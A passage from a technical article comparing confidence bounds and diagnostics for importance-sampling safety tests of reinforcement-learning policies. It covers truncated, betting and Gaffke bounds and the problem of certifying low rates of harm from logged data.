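| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best threshold was around 100. Anderson's bound treats about 430 of the 100,000 values as zero here. The fall from 0.191 to 0.055 means that the runs with those values supplied about 70% of the average.

The paper gives the range as about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, but the last two results in the table both imply a range near 1.5 billion. With either figure, both bounds are useless and the four rank in the same order.

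The marketing simulator was a harder test because clicks are rare. With 2 million runs from the old policy, the truncated bound reached 0.077 clicks per user, against true values of about 0.0765 for the old policy and 0.086 for the new one. That was enough to certify an improvement, though a much smaller one than the new policy offered. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound never rose above −22 at any sample size tested, up to about 20 million runs.

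The margin of 0.0005 at 2 million runs is small. The plotted bounds are averages over ten trials, and the largest standard deviation at any point was 0.002. Thomas and colleagues do not give the standard deviation at 2 million runs, so it is unclear how often a single log of that size would pass.

They thought the guaranteed gain might be too small to justify the cost of deployment, so they collected 3 million more runs of the old policy, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for 1 million runs and recomputed the bound from all 6 million. The paper gives the result as 0.81, presumably a misprint for 0.081, since the true value is 0.086.

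This sequence is a sensible way to run a business, but it weakens the stated confidence. If each of three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%.

### Weights corrected to reduce extreme errors

Another approach is to change the weights smoothly instead of cutting them off. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, first show why the plain estimate needs help. They construct cases with bounded returns in which, with probability at least δ, its error is roughly

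√( (I − 1) / (δn) )

or more, where I is the second moment of the weight. As δ gets smaller, this grows like 1/√δ. An average of normally distributed values has an error that grows only like √ln(1/δ), and an estimator with that property is *subgaussian*. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.0005 makes the first kind of error ten times as large and the second only 1.6 times.

Their corrected weight is

w_λ = w / (1 − λ + λw)

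for some λ between 0 and 1. It leaves a weight of 1 unchanged, pulls other weights towards 1 and never exceeds 1/λ. With the best λ and returns between 0 and 1, the error in either direction is at most

(2 + √3) × √( 2I ln(1/δ) / (3n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ for that direction. This has the subgaussian form. It also contains the second moment, which grows exponentially with T, so the correction does not remove the problem of long runs.

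In the running example, the margin is 1.14 at T = 20, which gives a lower bound of about −0.27. At T = 50 the margin is about 115. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives the *uncorrected* estimate a margin of about 0.97 at T = 20. The corrected weights have the smaller guaranteed margin only when δ is below about 0.03, because of the constant in front of the formula. They are designed for error probabilities much smaller than 5%.

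Two features make the method less suitable than truncation for this kind of test. First, the correction raises every weight below 1, so its bias can be positive or negative, and the margin has to cover both. Second, setting λ requires the second moment, which in a problem with many states depends on how the environment behaves. Metelli and colleagues show how to estimate λ from the log, but the guarantee then requires a finite third moment and a sufficiently large n.

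In one of their experiments, π_b and π_e were normal distributions with variances 1 and 1.9 and slightly different means. They estimated the average of a function with values between −100 and 100. With 1,000 samples, the average error was 5.8 for plain importance sampling, 4.2 with truncation, 3.5 with the theoretically best λ and 2.1 with the estimated λ. Although the estimated λ had the lowest error, its guarantee does not cover this experiment because the third moment of the weights is infinite.

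The benefit was smaller on tasks with finitely many actions. On one dataset with 20,000 samples, plain importance sampling was slightly more accurate than the corrected version. All of these experiments involve a single decision, and the paper leaves problems with more decisions to future work. The correction also keeps the estimate differentiable in the policy's parameters, which helps in searching for a candidate policy but not in testing one.

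### Why small-sample bounds help little here

Phan and colleagues present a family of guaranteed bounds and prove that one of them is never looser than Anderson's. For importance weights, though, using it instead of Anderson's bound in a safety test is likely to bring only a slight gain.

The paper deals with upper bounds on a mean, so a lower bound requires reversing the data. The advantage of the paper's bound over Anderson's then comes from also using the upper end of the range, which for weighted returns is b. The two bounds are equal when b is infinite, and will usually be close to equal when b is in the thousands or billions. In the paper's simulations, the improvement was clear for data skewed to the right and small for data skewed to the left. Importance weights are skewed to the right, but reversing them skews them to the left.

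The method also needs a lot of computation, because it solves an optimisation problem for each of about 10,000 random draws. This takes a few seconds for 50 values, but a log has thousands. The method is better suited to a small trial with outcomes on a fixed scale, although it was also intended for importance-weighted returns.

### Bounds from betting

A newer family of bounds treats the test as a gambling game. Suppose the analyst wants to rule out the claim that μ is at most m. Start with a wealth of 1, and after each run multiply it by

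1 + λ × (X − m)

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1/m, fixed before the run is examined. If μ really is at most m, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the wealth does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that the probability of its ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. So if the wealth reaches 20, the analyst can reject m at δ = 0.05. The lower bound is the smallest m that survives.

This does not depend on the range b. The gambler's worst outcome is X = 0, which multiplies the wealth by 1 − λm, a factor that is never negative. A huge weight can only increase the wealth, so the rare large values that ruin the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound do not harm this one.

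*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) developed the method for data with a known range. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of it, each with its own way of setting the stakes. Better stakes adapt to the variance and skew of the data.

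*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies it to importance-weighted rewards. The paper shows why the maximum weight is a poor guide with the example of a trial that gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Nearly all the weights for the new treatment are 5, yet a bound based on the maximum would have to allow for weights of 1,000.

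Their setting has one decision per person, with rewards between 0 and 1. The basic argument only requires X to be non-negative and have mean μ given the past, so it also applies to whole runs, where X is the importance-weighted return.

The bounds are also *anytime-valid*, which means the probability that the bound is ever too high, at any sample size, is at most δ. An analyst can compute the bound after 2 million runs, collect 3 million more because the result is disappointing, and compute it again at the same confidence level, as the marketing experiment required. The behaviour policy can change between runs, provided each run is weighted by the probabilities in force at the time. The guarantee does not hold if the analyst changes the candidate and keeps the old data.

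When the sample size is fixed in advance, that extra protection makes the bound looser. *STaR-Bets* (2025) argues that stakes for a fixed sample should not be designed to do nearly as well as the best constant stake, and develops a betting scheme for that case. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) derives stakes from the most powerful test for normal data. Its method ends with a random draw independent of the data, so two analysts with the same log can get different bounds. The method is also designed for bounded data, and it is unclear how well it would do when the bound on X is in the billions.

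### Gaffke's bound

In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a lower bound that is simple to describe:

1. Add a zero to the n values of X.
2. Draw n + 1 random shares that add up to 1, with every such set of shares equally likely. (Draw n + 1 exponential random numbers and divide each by their sum.)
3. Compute the average of the n + 1 values, weighted by these shares.
4. Repeat many times. The bound is the value that a fraction δ of these averages fall below.

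With a single run, this gives δX. That is Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ.

For two decades nobody could prove that the bound was valid in general. In 2021 Phan and colleagues still listed it among bounds that do well in practice but lack a proof. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible but asymptotically efficient* that Vlassis and Thomas have now proved it. The theorem requires the values to be independent and non-negative. It does not require them to have an upper limit or be identically distributed, so it applies to a log of importance-weighted returns.

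Ming and colleagues also describe a version of the betting test in which the analyst picks a single stake after seeing all the data. This version is valid for a fixed number of independent runs, but Gaffke's bound is at least as high as its bound for every possible log. A related result in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) also covers non-negative data without an upper limit and doesn't require full independence.

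The running example shows how much difference this makes:

| Bound | What it needs besides independent runs | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | known b | −147 | −197 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | known b | −10 | −14 million |
| Corrected weights | known second moment | −0.27 | −114 |
| Anderson | a single behaviour policy | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Truncated | c chosen on other data | 0.50 | 0.04 |
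| Optimised bet | fixed n | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Gaffke | fixed n | about 0.78 | about 0.2 |

If the required level were 0.6, a test at T = 20 would usually return No Solution Found with the truncated bound, but would usually accept the policy with either of the last two bounds, without needing more data. At T = 50, the figures for those two make them look somewhat better than they usually are, because the figures include the average effect of very rare runs. In the 64% of logs that contain no run with 39 or more A's, the optimised bet gives about 0.13.

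*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides Python and R packages, both called gaffke, that compute the bound without random draws, in under a millisecond for data with a few distinct values. They return a two-sided interval, so the analyst can get a one-sided bound at δ = 0.05 by setting the error level to 0.10 and using the lower end. That end depends only on the observed values and the lowest possible one, so a list of the observed weighted returns plus zero is enough, though it makes the upper end meaningless. Abraham's random tests used up to 20 distinct values, but a log may contain thousands, so it would be wise to check the result against the simulation above.

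Abraham also compared interval widths for data with the values 0, 0.5 and 1. With 30 observations, the average width was 0.27 for Gaffke's interval, 0.32 for a betting interval, 0.43 for Anderson's, 0.47 for Hoeffding's and 0.85 for empirical Bernstein. Empirical Bernstein was the widest because its range term is large when n is small. These data are very different from importance weights, but the three narrowest intervals are in the same order as in the running example.

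Gaffke's bound is not the best possible. Ming and colleagues construct a valid test that is never less powerful than Gaffke's and sometimes more powerful, but it does not yet yield a generally tighter bound. They also prove that for data between 0 and 1, the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the usual interval based on a normal approximation as n grows. With long runs, getting close to that width would take far more data than an ordinary log holds.

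For a new test with a fixed sample, Gaffke's bound looks like the best default, with the truncated bound as a fallback for anyone who prefers an older proof. If the analyst may look at the data more than once, a betting bound with stakes set in advance is the safer choice.

### A limit that no bound can pass

Another inequality could not do much better than this at T = 50, as two versions of the running example show. In one, every run returns 1. In the other, runs with 39 or more A's return 0 and all others return 1. Both versions use the same policies, so they have the same weights.

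Under π_b, such runs occur about once in 22,000, so a log of 10,000 runs has a 64% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the two versions produce identical logs. But π_e produces such runs 71% of the time, so its expected return is 1 in the first version and 0.29 in the second.

A valid bound may exceed 0.29 in at most 5% of logs from the second version. In the first version, it can exceed 0.29 only in those same logs or in the 36% that contain a run with 39 or more A's, so in at most 41% of logs. This limit holds for any formula, even if the analyst knows the weights exactly. With a million runs, no valid bound can exceed 0.69 in half of all logs, by the same argument applied to runs with 42 or more A's.

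The argument depends on treating each run's return as a single number that could be anything between 0 and 1. Sometimes an analyst knows more about how the return arises, for example that each reward depends only on the last few actions. The analyst can then rule out the second version and may be able to certify more from the same log.

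## Normal and bootstrap intervals, and the checks to make before trusting them

The older guaranteed bounds reject too many good policies. An *approximate interval* can also certify more from the same log, but its error rate approaches δ only as the log grows. Thomas and colleagues compared the truncated bound with a t-test and a bootstrap on Mountain Car. The truncated bound needed the most runs to certify an improvement and the bootstrap needed the fewest, sometimes only 50. All three led to an optimal policy with 5,000 runs, so the approximate methods needed less data without changing the final result.

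A test that uses such an interval is quasi-Seldonian, or what the 2015 paper calls *semi-safe*. Thomas and colleagues argue that when the environment changes over time, assuming that the average is normally distributed may do less damage than assuming that the environment stays the same. That may be true, but a test that makes both assumptions can fail if either is wrong.

### The one-sided t-test

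With s for the standard deviation of the importance-weighted returns in the log, the t-test's lower bound is

μ ≥ X̄ − t × s / √n

where t is the 1 − δ percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, t is 1.645. The runs must be independent, and there must be enough of them for their average to be close to normally distributed.

In the running example at T = 20, with every return equal to 1, the exact mean and variance give a bound of 0.64. About 82% of logs contain no run with 19 or 20 A's. In those logs, the average is slightly lower than the exact mean and the standard deviation is much lower than the exact one, so the bound is typically about 0.73. This is better than the truncated bound of 0.50, but not clearly better than Gaffke's bound, which is 0.78 and has a proof. The case for the t-test was stronger in 2015, when the truncated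 bound was the main alternative.

### The BCa bootstrap

A bootstrap uses the log itself to estimate how much the average would vary from one log to another. Thomas and colleagues use a version called *bias-corrected and accelerated*, or BCa:

1. Draw n values from the log at random, with replacement, and take their average. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages.
2. Find the share of these averages that fall below X̄, and convert it to a normal score z_0. A share of one half gives z_0 = 0.
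3. Leave out each run in turn and recompute the average. The skewness of these n averages gives a second correction, a, which is positive when the data have a long upper tail.
4. With z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05, compute z_L = z_0 − (z − z_0) / (1 + a(z − z_0)).
5. The bound is the percentile of the sorted averages that corresponds to z_L.

Without the two corrections, the bound would be the 5th percentile. For 20 draws from the skewed distribution in the experiment below, the corrections typically raise it to about the 8th percentile.

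BCa assumes that, after its corrections, resampled averages vary around X̄ in the same way that X̄ varies around μ. The average needn't be normally distributed, but for this assumption to hold, the log must resemble the distribution that produced it, including the parts of the tail that affect the average.

### The 2015 error-rate experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the three methods on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which is skewed to the right. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values, with 100,000 trials, and counted how often each bound exceeded the true mean. The truncated bound never exceeded it. The t-test bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples, and the rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The rate for BCa stayed near 5% at every sample size.

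The t-test is conservative because of the direction of the skew. When a sample's average is too high, the cause is usually a few very large values, which also raise the standard deviation and so widen the margin.

They describe the gamma distribution's upper tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but it is much milder for long runs. The gamma distribution's standard deviation is 0.71 times its mean, while that of the weight in the running example is 21.6 times its mean at T = 20 and about 2,180 times at T = 50. About one gamma draw in 23 million exceeds ten times the mean, compared with about one run in 48 at T = 20. Matching the relative precision of 20 gamma draws would take about 18,700 runs at T = 20 and 190 million at T = 50. The experiment shows how the methods respond to moderate skew, but it is weak evidence of how they perform on logs that lack most of the tail.

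### Runs that are missing from the log

The t-test estimates variation from the observed values, and the bootstrap resamples them. If a kind of run never occurs in the log, neither method can account for it.

The effect of missing runs depends on what they would have added to the estimate. In the typical T = 50 log from earlier, where the average weight is about 0.28, the t-test gives a lower bound of about 0.10, which is valid because it is below the true mean of 1. An upper bound from the same log would be about 0.46, less than half the true mean. If returns are non-negative, missing runs with large weights can only make it harder to pass a test that requires a minimum return. When the test sets a limit on harm, missing such runs makes it easier to pass, so a harmful policy can be approved.

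A floor on return can also be unsafe. Suppose π_b and π_e are identical, so every weight is 1, and each run returns 0 with probability 2% and 1 otherwise. The expected return is then 0.98. A log of 50 runs has a 36% chance of containing no failures, in which case the t-test's margin is zero and every bootstrap average is 1, so both methods put the bound at 1. A test that requires a return of 0.99 would therefore wrongly accept the policy 36% of the time, instead of at most 5%. Gaffke's bound for the same 50 successes is 0.94.

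Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance can't show that there are enough runs for an accurate estimate. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance of the average falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same size works for every pair of policies, provided the returns are between 0 and 1. But the number of runs needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, depending on the policies. Their upper bound on the sample size is roughly 10^303 for ε = 0.1, so the theorem establishes the problem in principle but not for logs of ordinary size.

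### The average weight

The simplest check compares the average weight in the log with 1:

w̄ = (w_1 + … + w_n) / n

An average weight w̄ well above 1 suggests wrong action probabilities or a few very large weights. If w̄ is well below 1, the log probably lacks runs that π_e would often produce, and 1 − w̄ is a rough estimate of the share of π_e's runs that are missing. In the typical T = 50 log, 1 − w̄ is 0.72. That log has no runs with 39 or more A's, which make up 71% of π_e's runs.

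This check is weak when the weights vary a lot. The earlier logging error, which recorded 0.5 instead of 0.51 for A, raises the mean weight to 1.27 at T = 20, but the standard error is 0.22, so an analyst could easily mistake the error for noise. Averaging the step ratios, each of which also has mean 1 under π_b, is far more sensitive. With 200,000 decisions in the log at T = 20, the average ratio has a standard error of about 0.0013, and the same logging error moves it to 1.012, about nine standard errors from 1.

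It also helps to compute the average weight using only the first t steps of each run, for every t up to T. These averages should all be near 1, and the t at which they fall well below 1 shows roughly how long a horizon the log can support.

### The largest run's share of the total weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend checking how much of the total weight comes from a single run:

Q = (largest weight) / (sum of all weights)

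They suggest accepting a sample size only if the mean of Q is below a threshold such as 0.01. One can estimate that mean in a simulation by drawing many samples, but a log gives only one value of Q. In their 100-step example, the estimated standard deviation was misleadingly small, but the mean of Q showed that small samples were inadequate.

In the running example, Q is typically about 8% at T = 20 and 34% at T = 50. The 1% threshold is strict, since meeting it at T = 20 would take about 1.2 million runs.

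A small Q is necessary for an accurate average weight but does not guarantee one. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample, restated here for policies. Suppose that π_b takes action C at the first step in one run in a million, π_e takes it in half its runs, and the policies otherwise behave alike. A run without C has a weight of about 0.5, and a run with C has a weight of 500,000. About 99% of logs with 10,000 runs contain no C. In those logs all the weights are equal and Q is 0.0001, the smallest possible value, even though π_e takes C in half its runs.

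### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single run has all the weight. Analysts read it as the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision. At T = 20 it is typically about 56 out of 10,000. At T = 50 it is about 7, which is a clear warning against trusting the intervals.

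Even an effective sample size of 7 is too high. Replacing the sums in the formula with their expected values gives n divided by the second moment of the weights, which is 21 at T = 20 and 0.002 at T = 50. With the actual sums, the formula can never give less than 1, however poor the log.

In the example with action C, the effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum, in 99% of logs. The problem does show in the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of about 1. But if π_e took C on only 5% of runs, the average would be 0.95. If other differences between the policies gave that average a standard error of 0.05 or more, the shortfall from 1 would look like noise. A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to distrust an approximate interval, but a high one is only weak evidence that the interval is reliable.

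### The Pareto k diagnostic

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, in its 2024 version, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. When k, the distribution's shape parameter, is positive, the probability of exceeding a large value x falls roughly like x^(−1/k), so a larger k means a slower fall. Only moments below order 1/k are then finite, so the variance is finite if k is below 1/2 and the mean is finite if k is below 1.

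The fit uses either the top fifth of the weights or the 3√n largest, whichever is fewer, which for 10,000 runs is 300. The 2017 draft of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* gives a guide to the result:

| Estimated k | Reading |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Importance sampling is very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but the plain estimate gets less accurate as k nears 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Smoothed weights still give useful estimates |
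| Above 0.7 | Convergence is too slow to be practical, and error estimates are unreliable |

The 2024 version lowers the limit on k for small samples to 1 − 1/log10(n) whenever that is less than 0.7, so the limit for 100 runs is 0.5. These limits apply to *smoothed* weights, in which values from the fitted curve replace the largest weights. A t-test on the original weights requires k below 1/2. Smoothing can also raise some weights, so the proof for the truncated bound doesn't apply to smoothed weights.

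For bounded weights, k describes the part of the tail that appears in the log, not the tail's eventual shape. At T = 20, a run with 17 A's has 16 times the weight of a run with 15, and runs with at least 17 A's are about 16 times rarer than runs with at least 15. A Pareto tail with k = 1 follows the same pattern. At T = 50, the comparable part of the tail gives a k of about 1.7. Both values are warnings, even though every moment of these weights is finite. A k fitted to the running example would be rough because the example has only a few distinct weights.

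An analyst should fit k to the importance-weighted returns as well as to the weights, since returns can change the tail. The R package loo and the Python package ArviZ can both fit k. In the example with action C, all the observed weights are equal, so there is no tail to fit.

### Comparing the log with the required sample size

The checks so far use only the logged weights, but Chatterjee and Diaconis's requirement of about exp(L) runs (47 at T = 20 and 15,000 at T = 50) depends on runs from π_e.

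With many states, L depends on which states π_e would visit, and the log may not show this. Averaging w × ln w over the log to estimate L does not help. In a typical T = 50 log the average is about 1.4, which would make four runs seem enough. A safer method is to compute KL(π_e, π_b) in each state from the two policies' action probabilities, take the largest value and multiply it by T. This gives an upper limit on L that does not depend on logged outcomes, but it can be far too high if the policies differ greatly only in states that π_e seldom visits.

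Rare outcomes take more runs to estimate. If 1% of runs have a bad outcome that is unrelated to the actions, estimating its probability with a small *relative* error takes about 100 times as many runs, or 4,700 at T = 20 and 1.5 million at T = 50.

The rule is also rough near the threshold. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition. As the problem and the log grow together, the average weight converges to 1 if and only if the weight of a run *drawn from π_e*, divided by n, converges to zero in probability. A log of exactly exp(L) runs usually fails this condition, because about half of π_e's runs have weights above exp(L).

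For a single log, one check is the share of π_e's runs that would have weights above n. This share is 1.2% at T = 20 and 58% at T = 50. The check also catches a case where the exp(L) rule fails. In the example with action C, half of π_e's runs have a weight of 500,000, but exp(L) is only 500, so 10,000 runs would seem to be plenty. The log weights there vary so much that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem only places the required number of runs between about 0.5 and 500,000.

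| Check, for 10,000 runs | T = 20 | T = 50 | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Largest run's share | 8% | 34% | 0.01% |
| Effective sample size | 56 | 7 | 10,000 |
| Pareto k | about 1 | about 1.7 | no tail to fit |
| exp(L) | 47 | 15,000 | 500 |
| Share of π_e's runs with weight above n | 1.2% | 58% | 50% |

The first four rows describe typical logs, and the last two come from the policies. In a problem with many states, calculating the last row requires a model of the environment, so the result is only as reliable as that model.

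If any check fails, the analyst should use a guaranteed bound. At T = 20, Gaffke's bound is still informative even though several checks give warnings. As with the truncation threshold, the analyst should choose between methods using the runs from the candidate search, not the test runs.

All the checks assume an accurate log. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) shows that some safety tests are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted data points.

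### Where a normal approximation works better

A normal approximation is much easier to defend when each run contains one decision. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, in which a learned policy chooses whether to treat each person and may abstain when the evidence is unclear. For the safety test, the existing policy's choice is used wherever the learned policy abstains, so the candidate policy differs from the existing one only where the data favour a change.

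The method can test up to five candidates on the same held-out data, each with a different reward for abstaining. It accepts the first one whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. To allow for the repeated tests, each bound uses δ/5 instead of δ, which raises the normal multiplier from 1.645 to 2.33.

They used simulated data to compare their method with two of the 2015 algorithms, one using the t-test and the other a clipped bound. They also compared it with a simpler learner that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, their method accepted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. The simpler learner did better than the others with 500 people or fewer. With 1,000 or more, their method found improvements most often and had the largest average gain among accepted policies.

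The experiment compares whole algorithms, so part of the advantage may come from better candidates rather than the asymptotic test. The setting also favours a normal approximation, because the probability of treatment always lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and so no weight can exceed 10. With the same limits on each of 20 successive decisions, a weight could reach 10^20, and we could no longer rely on the error rates from this experiment.

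## Testing a limit on harm instead of a floor on return

A policy can raise its average return and still do serious harm more often, if its gains on other runs outweigh the harm. A user who wants to rule this out can set a limit on the share of runs that do harm. Let H be 1 for a harmful run and 0 otherwise, so that the mean of H under π_e is this share. The test accepts π_e only if an upper bound on the share is at or below the user's limit.

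*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) defines harm as the expected harmfulness of a language model's responses, and its algorithm returns No Solution Found if the upper bound on that value is too high. Harm can also mean a return at or below some threshold. For this case, *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses importance sampling to estimate the cumulative distribution of π_e's returns, with a confidence band around it. The top of the band at the threshold is an upper bound on the share of harmful runs.

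### Why truncation fails for an upper bound

Truncation lowers the mean of the weighted values, so it can push an upper bound below the true value.

In the running example at T = 20, suppose a run is harmful exactly when it has 16 or more A's. Then 63% of the evaluation policy's runs are harmful. With the threshold of 50 that worked best for the lower bound, the mean of the truncated wH is only 0.28. The empirical Bernstein margin adds 0.14, which gives an "upper bound" of about 0.43. A user who allowed harm in at most half of all runs would therefore accept this policy, even though its true rate of harm is above that limit.

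*Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) notes that the usual optimality results for estimators of heavy-tailed losses treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, while someone who acts on the estimate is mainly worried about being too optimistic. Truncation pulls the estimate down, which is pessimistic when X is a return but optimistic when X is a harm.

### Subtracting the largest value before weighting

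Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, solve this by moving the long tail to the other side. Their Theorem 5 rests on the fact that the weights have mean 1. For any constant ξ fixed in advance,

mean of wX = mean of w(X − ξ) + ξ

The two sides have the same mean, but the values inside them can have very different distributions. To get an upper bound:

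1. Set ξ to the largest value that X can take, and subtract it from X *before* multiplying by the weight. Every w(X − ξ) is then zero or negative, and the long tail points downwards.
2. Choose a threshold c and replace every value below −c by −c. This can only raise the mean.
3. Compute an upper bound on the mean of the truncated values. It is also an upper bound on the mean of w(X − ξ).
4. Add ξ back.

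For harm that is either 0 or 1, ξ is 1 and w(H − 1) is the same as −w(1 − H). The procedure becomes

upper bound on harm = 1 − (lower bound on the mean of w(1 − H))

Since w(1 − H) is never negative, the truncated bound, Gaffke's bound and the betting bounds all apply to it. In the example with T = 20, the harmless runs have at most 15 A's, so their weights are at most 11.8. A threshold of 50 therefore truncates none of them, and the upper bound on harm is about 0.71, above the true value of 0.63.

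The idea is older than the 2021 paper. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call it mirroring and use it to turn their betting lower bound into an anytime-valid upper bound. They trace its use in off-policy evaluation to 2015 work by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) has an equivalent result for clipped weights. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, the true mean exceeds the clipped mean by at most M × (1 − mean clipped weight). With M = 1, this gives the same limit on harm as truncating the weights in w(1 − H).

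A little algebra shows what the subtraction does to an estimate from a log with average weight w̄:

1 − average of w(1 − H) = average of wH + (1 − w̄)

The first term on the right is the harm recorded in the log. The second is the shortfall in the average weight, a rough estimate of the share of π_e's runs missing from the log. The new estimate therefore counts missing runs as harmful, while the plain average of wH counts them as harmless.

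The same holds when the support condition fails. In that case wH leaves out any harm that π_b never causes, but the upper bound computed from w(1 − H) is still valid.

### A harmful policy that passes

Suppose that, at T = 50, a run is harmful exactly when it has 40 or more A's. Then 58% of the evaluation policy's runs are harmful, but there is an 89% chance that a log of 10,000 runs contains no harmful runs.

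In such a log, wH is zero for every run, so its average and sample variance are 0. The t-test and the bootstrap then put the upper bound on harm at 0, and the policy passes at any limit. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% is therefore wrong in 89% of logs. In the other 11%, even a single harmful run pushes the average above 1, so the policy fails.

Here are the upper bounds from a typical log without a harmful run:

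| Method | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|
| t-test or bootstrap on wH | 0 |
| Optimised bet on w(1 − H) | about 0.87 |
| t-test on w(1 − H) | about 0.90 |
| Truncated bound on w(1 − H) | about 0.96 |

Rewriting the constraint matters far more here than the choice of bound. With w(1 − H), the policy fails even the t-test, which has no guarantee.

But the test would also reject a harmless policy. Suppose that no run is harmful and everything else stays the same. In 89% of logs, the data are identical to those from the harmful version, so the earlier limit on every lower bound has a counterpart for upper bounds. Whichever inequality is used, the upper bound on the harmless policy's rate of harm is at least 58% in at least 84% of logs (the 89% less the 5% of errors that δ allows).

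### An upper bound that leaves the tail where it is

Another valid way to bound harm uses wH itself. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, study problems with one decision per run and point out that the two tails of an importance-weighted average behave differently. If rewards are non-negative, the average can be far too high, but it can never fall below zero. Its lower tail is light, and the second moment controls it. They advise against two-sided inequalities for such averages, because these loosen both bounds to allow for the heavy upper tail.

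An upper bound on harm has to guard against an average that is too low, so the light tail is the relevant one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

harm ≤ average of wH + √( 2M ln(1/δ) / n )

where M is the second moment of wH or anything larger. Since H is at most 1, the second moment of the weight will do. In the running example this follows from the two policies alone, and with many states the analyst can use the upper limit that comes from working backwards through the steps.

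This explains why the t-test on wH fails even though the lower tail is light. The test estimates the second moment from the log, and in the dangerous case the estimate is 0. If we use the weight's true second moment of 4.75 million instead, the bound on harm at T = 50 is about 53, so the policy fails the test. At T = 20 with no harmful run in the log, the bound is 0.53. For a harmless policy, the truncated bound on w(1 − H) is about 0.50, and Gaffke's bound is about 0.22.

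### How much data a low limit needs

Most users would want a limit much lower than 50%. Suppose the limit is 1%, T is 20 and the true harm is zero. Every w(1 − H) then equals w, with variance 468. On a normal approximation, the margin falls to 0.01 when

n = 468 × (1.645 / 0.01)² ≈ 12.7 million

Even then, the policy passes only about half the time, because the average weight is below 1 in about half of all logs. Passing in 95% of logs takes four times as many runs. Testing π_e by running it directly takes only about 300 runs if none is harmful, because a policy that does harm in 1% of its runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without harm (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495).

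| Way of showing that harm is below 1% at T = 20 | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Harm-free runs of π_e itself | 299 |
| Normal approximation on w(1 − H), to pass half the time | 13 million |
| Second-moment bound on wH | 28 million |
| Normal approximation on w(1 − H), to pass 95% of the time | 51 million |
| Empirical Bernstein bound on w(1 − H), to pass about half the time | 53 million |

The second-moment bound works well here because a harmless policy produces no harmful runs. The bound then depends only on n, and the policy passes every time once the log is large enough. The normal approximation would need about 129 billion runs at T = 50.

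A better inequality might reduce these numbers, but not to near 300. Suppose harm occurs only when all 20 actions are A. The evaluation policy does this in 1.15% of its runs, which is over the limit, while π_b does it about once in a million. A log of 630,000 runs has a 55% chance of containing no such run, and it then looks the same as it would if the evaluation policy were harmless. By the same reasoning as at T = 50, no valid test can pass the harmless policy in more than half of logs of that size.

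The log is so inefficient because certifying a low rate of harm requires evidence about nearly everything π_e does. The log can lack a third of π_e's runs and still be enough to certify a floor of 0.6 on the return, but it can lack at most 1% of them when the goal is to certify a 1% limit on harm. The last few percent of runs to be covered are the ones with the largest weights.

Collecting 300 runs of π_e defeats the purpose of the test if a harmful run could injure someone. If the analyst has a good simulator, or can have people check each action before it takes effect, direct runs require far fewer resources than importance weighting. This advantage shrinks when the limit is extremely low, because showing that the probability of harm is below one in ten million takes about 30 million harm-free runs.

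Importance sampling can help with such rare events when the analyst chooses the sampling policy. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change a model's parameters to create a second model, sample from it, and correct the results with importance weights. They tested more than 300 rare events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the settings where they could best verify the results, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the same computation. A log of cautious past behaviour doesn't offer this advantage, because it contains fewer harmful runs than π_e would produce.

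### Error rates in the 2021 experiments

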